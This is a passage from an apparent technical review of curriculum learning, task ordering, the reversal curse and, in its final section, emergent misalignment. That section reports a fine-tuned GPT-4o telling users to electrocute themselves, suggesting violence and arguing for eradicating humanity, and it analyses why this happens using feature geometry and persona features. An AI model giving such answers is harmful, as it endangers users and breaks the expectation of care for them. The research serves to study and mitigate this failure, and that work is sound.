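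To preserve the first phase, Saglietti and colleagues added an elastic penalty to the loss of the second phase:

(γ₁₂ / 2) |W₂ − W₁|²

W₁ is the list of weights at the end of the first phase, W₂ is the current list, and γ₁₂ sets how strongly the penalty pulls W₂ toward W₁. If this penalty is as strong as the example's penalty on large weights, the weights end at (0.75, 0.25). The method resembles elastic weight consolidation, which reduced forgetting in Lee and colleagues' student networks.

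With the penalty, easy-first training nearly always gave the best final accuracy, followed by hard-first training and then by training on all the data at once. The benefit was largest when few inputs were relevant and the share of easy examples was close to the share of relevant inputs. When more than half of the inputs were relevant, splitting the data into phases could lower accuracy by more than the ordering raised it. Saglietti and colleagues tested the method on pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs, where a single-layer network had to classify the left photograph and ignore the right one. Starting with pairs in which the right photograph was faint improved accuracy on the hard pairs, particularly when easy pairs made up much of the data.

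### Easy examples first in human vision

Irrelevant features also affect how much people benefit from the order of examples. Pashler and Mozer (2013) taught people to sort cartoon creatures into two groups by a single feature, such as the length of their horns. Some participants started with creatures that exaggerated the relevant difference, a method called fading. Fading did not help when the creatures varied only in the relevant feature, but it helped a great deal when three quarters of the features were irrelevant. Saglietti and colleagues compare these results with their theoretical student, which shows the same trend. The human experiments tested only these two levels of irrelevant variation, so they support the direction of the effect but not the shape of the curve.

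Training on easy examples first helps more with some new cases than with others. In an experiment on sounds, people and rodents trained this way benefited most on cases of intermediate difficulty, and the theory reproduces this pattern for some settings. But in studies of medical images, people who started with easy cases did worse than a control group on hard ones. Saglietti and colleagues did not find this disadvantage in their model.

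### Why large networks gain less

The loss of a network with hidden layers can have many valleys, so convexity cannot explain why order often matters little in these networks. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to overparameterisation, having many more weights than the task requires. In the paper's task, the inputs form four clusters hidden among many irrelevant dimensions. As in XOR, two opposite clusters have one label and the other two have the other. A network with one hidden layer needs at least four hidden units, one for each cluster. If two units settle on the same cluster early in training, another cluster may end up with no unit.

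An easy example in this task lies up to three times as far from the centre as a normal one, so its cluster is easier to detect through the noise. With four hidden units and a moderate amount of noise, starting with easy examples made the network more likely to cover all the clusters. With very little noise, the same order slightly reduced coverage, because easy examples suppress the random fluctuations that can free a unit from a bad position. With very strong noise, no order worked within the training time.

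Adding hidden units can replace the curriculum. If each unit settled on one of the four clusters at random, four units would cover all the clusters in 9% of cases, eight units in 62% and sixteen in 96%. In the simulations, which used up to 256 units, very large networks covered every cluster with or without a curriculum.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found a similar decline in networks trained on altered images. On Fashion-MNIST pictures with added noise, the advantage of easy-first training grew with layer width up to 100 units, then shrank. On CIFAR-10 photographs with distracting frames, it was smaller in networks with more filters, the units that detect local patterns. The Fashion-MNIST comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the easy-first networks finished training on noisy pictures like those in the test and with a lower learning rate, while the others trained on a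 constant mixture.

### Ordering whole tasks

"Easy first" doesn't help with ordering several tasks of similar difficulty. Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, derived a formula for the total error on all tasks after a linear network has learned them one after another. If the tasks require the same outputs from correlated inputs, the formula reduces to a simple procedure in which each task is a single input with the correct answer 1. Correcting the answer for one task by some amount changes the answer for another by that amount times the correlation between the two tasks' inputs.

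Suppose task B has a correlation of 0.5 with both A and C, and A and C have a correlation of 0.25 with each other. After learning A, the network answers 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C. If C comes next, the network has to raise its answer for C by 0.75, which also raises its answer for B to 0.875. Learning B then requires a correction of only 0.125, which does little damage to A and C. If B comes second instead, the last correction, on C, is 0.5. The possible orders, apart from those that merely exchange A and C, leave these errors:

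| Order | Error on A | Error on B | Error on C | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B, A, C | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.20 |
| A, C, B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The best order ends with B, the most typical task, and puts the two least similar tasks next to each other. Li and Hiratani propose both features as general rules. They derived these rules by starting with equally correlated tasks and calculating how the final error changes when one pair becomes slightly more similar.

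Part of this change depends on how early the pair occurs, and part on how far apart the two tasks are in the sequence. Similarity between early tasks adds more error than similarity between late ones, so the least typical tasks should come first and the most typical last. Similarity reduces the error more when the tasks are far apart than when they are neighbours, so neighbouring tasks should be dissimilar. Bell and Lawrence had found in 2022 that sequences with dissimilar neighbours worked best for image networks, although they had expected the opposite.

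When five tasks formed a chain, with each task most similar to the next, training on them from one end of the chain to the other was among the worst orders. The worst order left about seven times as much error as the best. A good order can look bad for most of training. In one simulation with tasks arranged in a tree, the order that finished best was worse than average until about the fourth task. The rule about typical tasks needs a fairly high average correlation between tasks and gave no reliable benefit when the correlation was small.

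For image tasks, the correlations are unknown. Li and Hiratani estimated the similarity of two tasks by training a network on each and testing it on the other without further training:

similarity = 1 − ½(√(error on B after training on A / chance error on B) + √(error on A after training on B / chance error on A))

The chance error is the error with shuffled labels. If the two ratios are 0.25 and 0.36, their square roots are 0.5 and 0.6, so the similarity is 1 − ½(0.5 + 0.6) = 0.45. For five tasks, this method requires training five networks instead of trying all 120 orders. The score depends on how the trained networks treat the tasks, so two tasks with similar-looking images can still have a low score.

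Li and Hiratani tested the rules on sets of five two-way classification tasks from Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used a network with two hidden layers for Fashion-MNIST and small convolutional networks for the CIFAR datasets. Each rule gave higher average accuracy across all tasks at the end of training than its reverse or random orders did, and putting typical tasks last worked slightly better than separating similar ones. The results show that the rules also hold in nonlinear networks, at least small ones that train on each task once, until they converge. Using the rules requires data from every task before training starts.

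### Ordering the text for a language model

Training a language model on a large collection of text resembles online learning, because the model usually processes each passage only once. But no one knows which features of a text count as irrelevant in Saglietti and colleagues' theory, so researchers estimate difficulty from signs such as rare words or long sentences.

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters (weights) on English web text in several orders and compared them with a baseline trained in random order. Most of the experiments used the smallest size and 10 billion tokens. With the successful orders, models reached the baseline's best average score on eight tests in 18 to 45% fewer steps, but much of the advantage had usually disappeared by the end of training. The gain lasted longer when models trained on ordered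 text first and randomly ordered text afterwards. Their final score was then up to 3.5% above the baseline for the 0.5-billion model and 2.0% above it for the 3-billion model.

Some of this gain comes from leaving out text. In three of the settings, the ordered run performed best before it reached the most difficult passages. Zhang and colleagues took the text used up to that point, shuffled it and trained new models on it. These models beat the original random baseline, which shows that dropping the remaining text helped. The ordered runs did better still on the same text, which is direct evidence that order matters. However, this comparison favours the ordered runs, because the text was cut off at their best point. The tests are also hard for such small models. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens scored 49% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, and 19% on ARC-Challenge,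 where guessing gives about 25%.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained for much longer, using 300 billion tokens for Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. They sorted the same passages by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency or by the variety of verbs, and again used a random order as the baseline. They trained the largest model only in random order and in order of verb variety.

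Elgaar and Amiri compared training runs by computing 14 statistics of the weights in each saved version of a model and fitting a statistical model that divides training into five phases. The 14-million-parameter models went through the same phases whatever the order of the training examples, but the time they spent in each phase differed. Some of this agreement is built into the method, because a single set of phases had to describe all the runs.

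The differences were clearest in small models and were small at 410 million parameters and above. Random order gave noisier gradients in models with up to 70 million parameters. In models with up to 160 million, it also caused the output layer to deteriorate late in training, as a few directions came to dominate. Effects on grammar tests were mixed. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one type of question by about 9 points on average, though not at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points.

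Reversing the verb-variety order removed much of the accuracy advantage it had given a small model. This doesn't show that difficulty was the cause, because sorting also changed which sources the text came from at each stage. The frequency order, for example, put much of the computer code early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late. Elgaar and Amiri therefore do not claim to have isolated the effect of difficulty.

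The largest reported gain comes from a study that used much less data. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) trained a RoBERTa model with 126 million parameters, which learns by filling in missing words, and a Llama model with 97 million. Each trained on up to 100 million words, and the random-order baseline reached that total by making ten passes through a set of 10 million. The researchers scored each passage by the average cosine between its gradient and those of the other passages. This is close to an average kernel similarity, so typical passages score high and unusual ones low.

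RoBERTa's average accuracy rose from 46.6% with random order to 59.0% with the best method, a gain of 12.42 points. But this method dropped the least influential half of the passages in each epoch and shuffled the rest, so the gain isn't evidence that a particular order helps. Sorting the sources by hand, from speech addressed to children to written English, raised accuracy by 11.77 points on the same data. All 13 alternatives to random order improved RoBERTa on this dataset, including pairs that sorted in opposite directions. Each combination of model, data and order had only one run, so an unusually poor run with random order could account for part of every gain. The Llama model gained at most 4.62 points, and some orders made it worse.

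Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent difference between putting the most influential passages first and putting the least influential first. They suggest that sorting may help by placing similar passages in the same batch.

The three studies disagree partly because they measured different stages of training:

| Study | Parameters | Training text | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.5 to 3 billion | 10 to 100 billion tokens | Faster early progress |
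| Elgaar and Amiri | 14 million to 1 billion | 300 billion tokens | Steadier late training in small models |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 97 and 126 million | Up to 100 million words, with repeats | Higher scores, regardless of direction |

Zhang and colleagues trained their main models on about 20 tokens per parameter, while Elgaar and Amiri trained their smallest on more than 20,000. An early gain in speed that shrinks as training continues fits the online theory. The theory does not cover the late deterioration in very small models, which would not appear in a shorter experiment. Repeated passes over a small dataset are closer to the replay setting, where theory gives little reason to expect a lasting benefit from order alone.

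The gains at 1 and 3 billion parameters seem to conflict with the finding that large networks benefit less. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues suggest that even very large language models may be small relative to the difficulty of their task. If so, parameter count alone would not predict the benefit. A better test of ordering by difficulty would sort passages within each source and keep the mixture of sources constant throughout training.

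## Why a fact learned in one form is not available in another

The order of words within a sentence can matter even more than the order of passages. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on sentences of the form "A is B" and found that the models could not answer questions that gave B and asked for A. They called this the reversal curse.

Their main experiment used invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, "the director of *A Journey Through Time*". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, then gave exactly the right answer to new questions at these rates:

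| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When tested in reverse, from description to name, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Using larger models, training on more facts and adding 30 facts stated in both orders made no difference. Yet models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt.

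Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, but when given a parent it had correctly named, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This result is less conclusive because the researchers could not check how often each fact appeared in each order in GPT-4's training text.

### Same meaning, different training

"Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*" and "The director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington" mean almost the same thing. (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a valid reversal needs the inverse relation, not just a swap of the sentence's two halves. A robin is a bird, but a bird need not be a robin.) However, most language models learn to predict each token from the tokens before it, so the first sentence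 trains the model to predict the film from Daphne's name, and the second trains it to predict her name from the film.

By the one-step formula, training on one sentence helps with the other only if their kernel is large. Suppose a model has two vectors for every entity, q for when it appears in a question and a for when it is a possible answer, and scores an answer by the dot product of the question entity's q and the answer entity's a. Training on the first sentence raises the score q(Daphne) · a(film) by moving these two vectors. The score for the reverse question is q(film) · a(Daphne), which uses neither vector, so the kernel is zero. If each entity had a single vector e for both roles, both scores would be e(Daphne) · e(film), and training would raise them equally.

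Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation. Training may add information about the description to the model's representation of the name, but adding information about the name to the representation of the description would not reduce the loss.

Rewording a fact is much less of an obstacle than reversing it. In *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 invented biographies. As it learned to complete sentences such as "He was employed at General Dynamics", it also improved at answering "Which company did Eden Benitez have a professional role at?" The researchers attribute the transfer to the answer shared by the sentence and the question, and cite the reversal curse as further evidence. But the question and the biography also share the person's name, so the experiment does not show which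 overlap matters.

### Fine-tuning compared with the prompt

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared two ways of giving a model the same new facts, fine-tuning and in-context learning. In-context learning puts the text in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Most of their datasets used made-up words so that the model could not already know the answers. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash by comparing the probabilities it gave to several possible answers.

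| Test | Fine-tuning | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, reversed | Near zero | Near perfect |
| "Femp are more dangerous than glon", reversed | Worse than the prompt | Somewhat better |
| "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." So all troff are yomp | Above chance | Much better |
| Reversals within a large body of related facts | Above chance | Better |
| Categories with only one known fact | Poor | Hardly better |

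On the celebrities, the fine-tuned model did worse than random guessing among the four names offered. It always favoured names that had been answers during training. Its score therefore reflects a bias towards familiar answers as well as a missing link from description to name.

The large body of facts described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, with made-up words for all the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Fine-tuning may have produced some correct reversals here because the model could infer them from other facts. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may infer that eagles are birds from the fact that eagles have wings. This result suggests that the reversal curse is strongest for isolated facts.

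Lampinen and colleagues also invented a procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. It turns 35^x into x^35 and *sin* into *meep*, and has a further rule for products. The model saw examples of some products, such as an exponential times a polynomial, and was tested on others, such as an exponential times a logarithm. With few examples, putting them in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them. Adding examples improved the results of fine-tuning but hardly changed those of prompting. Accuracy on the held-out combinations was about the same as on new examples of familiar ones, so the model did not show the failure on new combinations seen in fixed-kernel models.

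On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did better with fine-tuning than with the information in its prompt. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also made the larger model much worse at using the prompt. The advantage of the prompt therefore depends on how well a model can process a long text. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models.

To combine the two methods, they had a model write inferences from the training text and added them to the fine-tuning data. Some rephrased or reversed single sentences, and others linked facts from different documents. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset worked about as well as the prompt on the celebrity reversals, and in many cases better on the large body of facts. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, had earlier improved reversals by training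 on text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact. Both approaches add the missing direction to the training text. Their success supports the explanation based on the training signal, but it does not show that a model has learned to reverse facts in general.

Splitting the enlarged documents into separate sentences improved the results further. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that once a document has stated a fact, the model can easily predict a later rephrasing, so it learns little from it. In the one-step formula, the prediction gap is small.

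### Reasoning before answering

A model that can reverse facts in its prompt might do better with facts learned in training if it first writes down what it remembers. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They fine-tuned the model on new facts, gave it a few worked examples of recalling and checking facts, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

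On syllogisms, the reasoning model performed nearly as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. It could recall "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded" in the order it had learned them, then combine them in its written reasoning. This skill carried over to a second set of facts, which the model had learned through fine-tuning alone. Adding inferences to the first set did not improve performance on the second, which suggests that this teaches particular associations rather than a general operation.

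Reasoning was less successful on strict reversals, where no chain of other facts leads to the answer. On the first set of facts, it did worse than adding inferences to the training data, probably because those inferences included the test questions. On the second set, it did better than that method but still much worse than putting the facts in the prompt.

On the celebrity dataset, the reasoning model found some of the reversed answers by search. When asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken, for example, it went through one name after another, recalled each person's description and compared it with the question. Every recall went from name to description, the direction the model had learned. This favours the view that the stored association works in only one direction, since the model had to search for the name instead of retrieving it from the description.

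Such a search fails if the model recalls a description wrongly or never generates the right name. To make the names available, Chaudhry and colleagues included training examples in which the model had to give a random name. Plain fine-tuning on the same data still failed, even with 16 attempts per question, so a bias against unfamiliar answers cannot be the whole explanation.

### One entity in two roles

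*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) proposes that the association works in only one direction because a transformer represents an entity differently when it reads the entity's name and when it predicts it, and fails to bind the two representations as the same entity. This resembles the model with separate question and answer vectors.

They first trained transformers on facts in which every entity and relation had its own learned vector instead of a name. For one group of entities, training included both directions of every fact, and for another group only one. The networks inferred the missing directions well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. (This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so second place counts as 0.5.)

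When Wang and Sun gave each entity a name made of two tokens, accuracy on the missing directions fell to 0.0%. Using the same token vectors for input and output did not help, which makes sense because the network has to build its representation of a two-token name in its hidden layers.

They then changed the training objective so that, instead of predicting the answer's name, the network predicted the representation that its lower layers produce when given that name as input. This pushes the two roles towards matching representations, and the networks became able to reverse facts, which is good causal evidence for the account.

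A second problem remained, which Wang and Sun call entanglement. If two names produce hidden activities α and β just before their representations form, one training step changes the first representation by

−ε|α|² g₁ − ε(α · β) g₂

where g₁ and g₂ are the slopes of the loss for the two representations. The second term is the part of the second person's correction that spreads to the first, with α · β acting as the kernel. Reversal became less accurate in deeper networks and when more people shared each first or last name. With 20 people per name, some deep networks scored close to zero.

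A memory layer, which gives each name nearly separate hidden units, improved the results greatly, while widening the layers helped only a little. But ordinary transformers with a memory layer still failed, so the mismatch between roles appears to be the main obstacle. The remedy also requires that designers know where in the network representations form and that each entity has only one name.

### Linking the roles through extra data

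Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to connect the two directions of a fact without changing the network's design. They proved that a one-layer transformer trained only on forward facts, such as "Alice's husband is Bob", scores Alice no higher than any other wife when asked for Bob's wife. If the training data also state that Alice is Alice and Bob is Bob, Alice gets the highest score.

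A simplified version with one couple, which leaves out the words for the relation, shows why:

| | Given Alice | Given Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Score for Alice | 1 | x |
| Score for Bob | 1 | 1 |

Training fixes three of the scores but not x, the score for the reverse association. In this kind of network, gradient descent tends to find the matrix with the smallest sum of singular values. The sum is 2.24 if x is 0 and 2 if x is 1, so gradient descent tends to learn the reverse association. Without the two identity statements, training fixes only the forward score, and the sum is smallest when x is 0.

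In practice, the wording of the identity statements affected whether a model learned reversals. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples. It learned no reversals from statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice". With "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and six copies of each forward fact, it answered about 50% of the reversed questions correctly. The second statement already contains the reverse relation with Alice as the answer, so it helps the model more than a bare identity does.

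Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but only 10% when they had three tokens. This fits Wang and Sun's account, in which the difficulty comes from combining a name's tokens into a consistent representation.

### One shared fact or two associations?

Another approach trains models to predict in both directions. In an early comparison, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) asked whether training in both directions creates one representation of a fact or two separate associations.

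They tested two objectives. Masked language modelling hides some words and trains the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. The other method keeps next-word prediction but first shows the model a copy of the sentence with some words blanked out. Most facts appeared in both orders in training, while the test facts appeared only in the forward order. The last column gives the accuracy when training never hid the entity that the reversed question asks for:

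| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Next-word prediction with blanks | Entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Made-up words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The models therefore succeeded only if they had been trained to predict that entity, which favours the training-signal explanation. But models that were never trained to produce a name may avoid giving it as an answer, as Lampinen and colleagues' fine-tuned model did, so the zeros do not prove that the fact was missing.

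Coda-Forno and colleagues compared hidden activity for 20 facts and their reversals, and found that the two directions had quite different representations. A linear classifier could not reliably tell whether a change in activity led from a fact to its reversal or to certain other facts. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate associations.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the training changes. Coda-Forno and colleagues measured activity at the point where the model predicts its answer. The two directions have different answers, so some difference in activity is expected even if both draw on one stored fact. A linear classifier could also miss a nonlinear connection between the two directions. Editing a stored fact in one direction and checking whether the other changes would be a more direct test. Berglund and colleagues cite earlier work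 in which such edits to ordinary language models did not carry over to the reverse direction, but Coda-Forno and colleagues did not try this on models trained in both directions.

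## Why narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour far from its data

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers on subjects that the training data never mention, even though it may fail to teach the model the reverse of a fact in that data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for the eradication of humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow, flawed dataset.

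Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as serving a harmless educational purpose. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither control had the same effect. So neither training on code nor the insecure code itself is enough to cause the change. In the harmful dataset, the assistant gives people security flaws they did not ask for, and this context seems to matter.

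The usual test consists of eight open questions, such as "What is your wish?" A second language model gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for agreement with human values and one for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for agreement and at least 50 for coherence.

### Features that share directions

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect by how a model stores features, which are properties it represents, such as rude language or file handling. A common hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction in the space of hidden activity, and that the activity for a given text is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

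Two hidden units allow only two perpendicular directions, so a network can store more than two features in them only if the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Minegishi and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that represents six features in two units and gives adjacent directions to features that often occur together.

To find the overlapping directions, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's hidden activity h. It converts h into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of which are zero, and rebuilds h as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is the direction of one feature. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it or the words it makes more likely. In Gemma-2 2B, some features associated with insecure code responded to file paths and user permissions, and the toxic features made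 swear words more likely.

Suppose fine-tuning on insecure code shifts the hidden activity by an amount α along the insecure-code direction, so that Δh = α d_code. The strength of any other feature j then changes by

Δf_j = d_j · Δh = α (d_j · d_code)

Suppose d_code, the direction for insecure code, is (1, 0) and a toxic feature has the direction (0.21, 0.98). Their cosine is 0.21, so a shift of 1 along d_code raises the toxic feature by 0.21, even though no training example was toxic. A feature perpendicular to d_code would not change.

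This derivation doesn't explain how the weight changes made in training shift the model's activity. It shows why a toxic feature might grow stronger while the model writes code, but not why that feature would also grow stronger when someone asks about the model's wish. That requires the same weight change to shift activity similarly for both prompts, which depends on the neural tangent kernel between them. Minegishi and colleagues did observe such a shift in Gemma-2 2B. During training, the model's activity on the eight test questions moved towards both the insecure-code and toxic features as the number of misaligned answers rose.

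### Does the overlap predict misalignment?

Minegishi and colleagues selected the 100 features that correlated most strongly with each kind of text. They then measured how close the code features came to the toxic ones, using the average of the highest cosines. They also counted misaligned answers after fine-tuning:

| Model | Cosine to toxic features: secure code | Cosine to toxic features: insecure code | Misaligned answers: secure code | Misaligned answers: insecure code |
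|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

In every model, insecure-code features were closer to toxic features than secure-code features were, and fine-tuning on insecure code caused more misalignment. Among the three Gemma models, those with higher cosine similarity also gave more misaligned answers.

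The pattern does not hold across model families. Llama-3.1 8B has the highest cosine but far fewer misaligned answers than Gemma-2 2B, while gpt-oss 20B has a low cosine and many misaligned answers. The rank correlation between cosine and misaligned answers over the five models is 0.3, and it falls to zero if we subtract the misaligned answers that fine-tuning on secure code also produced. This subtraction also changes the order within the Gemma family, with increases of 41, 47 and 6. Cosines from different models may not be comparable, since each model has its own hidden dimensions and autoencoder.

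Comparing datasets within one model avoids this problem. In Gemma-2 2B, the features for incorrect health, career and legal advice had cosine similarities to toxic features of 0.254, 0.270 and 0.280, respectively. Training on these datasets produced 297, 419 and 347 misaligned answers, compared with 97 for insecure code, whose features were less similar to the toxic ones. Legal advice was closest to the toxic features but produced fewer misaligned answers than career advice, so the order does not match exactly. Still, each of the three advice datasets produced at least three times as many misaligned answers as insecure code.

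Minegishi and colleagues also used the overlap to filter data. They mixed secure and insecure code, removed part of the mixture in one of three ways, and trained Gemma-2 2B on the rest. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 1.70 |
| A random half | 84 | 1.77 |
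| Those a language model judged harmful | 59 | 1.82 |
| The half nearest to toxic features | 57 | 1.76 |

Removing the half of the training examples nearest to toxic features cut misalignment by 34.5%, about as much as filtering with a language model as judge. The filter may have picked out the more damaging examples rather than simply removing most of the insecure code, because the model predicted insecure code no worse than it did after random removal. But training on secure code alone had produced 56 misaligned answers in this model, so no filter had much room to do better. Minegishi and colleagues call their evidence mainly correlational because they did not alter the feature directions themselves and check whether misalignment changed.

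### A persona, or a solution that is easier to learn

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) also uses sparse autoencoders, but compares a model's activity before and after fine-tuning. The comparison revealed several "misaligned persona" features. One of them, a toxic persona, controlled emergent misalignment most strongly and could be used to predict which models would show it. Other researchers describe this control as causal, which goes beyond a correlation between cosines and counts. Wang and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in models that had never received safety training, so losing that training cannot be the whole explanation.

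According to the persona account, a toxic persona feature produces the harmful answers. The overlap account suggests why fine-tuning on insecure code would strengthen that feature. Both accounts can be true if the toxic persona feature lies close to the features of insecure code.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) offer a different reason. They compared a general solution, in which the model becomes harmful on all subjects, with a narrow one, in which it gives bad answers only on the subject of the fine-tuning data. According to Reddy and colleagues' summary, the general solution had a lower loss, was more stable and had more influence on text like that used in pre-training. The theory of modes makes this plausible, because pre-training could already have developed a strong direction for being harmful in general, while being harmful only about medicine would require the model to learn a new distinction.

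In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to avoid the general solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using different schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on other subjects at an equal or lower training loss. This fits Soligo and colleagues' claim, although changing the schedule is a weak way to search for a different solution.

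### How far the misalignment spreads

Narrow fine-tuning affects some questions more than others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they took the representation in a middle layer of the model before fine-tuning and measured its cosine distance from the average representation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts farther from the training data received less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was only −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the more distant prompts were not simply ones that already received less harmful answers.

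These correlations overstate how well distance predicts a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts with similar distances before correlating them with distance, and reported the best layer for each combination. For the three datasets of bad advice, but not for insecure code, the nearer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more freedom to say something harmful.

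Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the fine-tuned network's score on each question, using only the activity that question produced before fine-tuning. The model explained 20 to 50% of the variation in scores. They had to fit it to scores from the fine-tuned network, so it can predict scores on new questions but not the effect of fine-tuning on an untested dataset.

Li and colleagues came closer to an experiment by changing the format of the training data while keeping the content. For example, they rewrote a question about the model's taste in music as a request for a function that returns its favourite kind. Misalignment was higher when the data were written as advice than as code, and changing the format reduced it by 52.5% on average. The test questions are closer in form to advice, so this result supports a role for similarity. However, a new format may also change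 how well the model learns the bad content.

Format also affects whether different datasets produce the same internal change. Soligo and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from each of several fine-tuned models and found that the cosine similarities between them were mostly above 0.8. In Olmo-3.1-32B, Li and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on medical advice reduced its misalignment, but removing the insecure-code direction increased it, so a single direction of general misalignment cannot explain these results.

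Li and colleagues also reject the persona account, because the effect of fine-tuning depends on a question's distance from the fine-tuning data, while the effect of prompting a model to be evil does not. This rules out a persona that fine-tuning switches on equally for every question, but not a persona feature that becomes stronger on some questions than on others.

Distance also has limits as a predictor. When Li and colleagues reworded a prompt or added random tokens to it, the change in distance did not predict the change in harmfulness. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores did predict it, which suggests that some differences between prompts matter much more than others.

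### Similarity between gradients

By the one-step formula, insecure code should affect harmful answers if the two have similar gradients. Reddy and colleagues tested this on 6,000 insecure and 6,000 matching secure examples. They computed a compressed gradient for each, using only the model's last four blocks of layers, and compared it with the gradients of harmful answers that the fine-tuned model had given. They report the probability that a random insecure example is more similar to the harmful answers than a random secure one, so 0.5 means no difference:

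| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The values after fine-tuning show a link between the narrow data and the broad behaviour, particularly in the Mistral model. But the first training steps depend on the gradients before fine-tuning, when the link was weak in one model and slightly reversed in the other. The similarity may therefore result from the training that caused the misalignment, or compressing the gradients may have hidden a similarity that was there from the start. The values after fine-tuning are also hard to interpret because the models had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, which alone could make the two sets' gradients differ.

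The link did not carry over reliably between models either. The fine-tuned Mistral model still gave a value of 0.832 with harmful answers from the Qwen model. But the fine-tuned Qwen model gave only 0.247 with harmful answers from Mistral, meaning secure code was usually more similar to the harmful answers.

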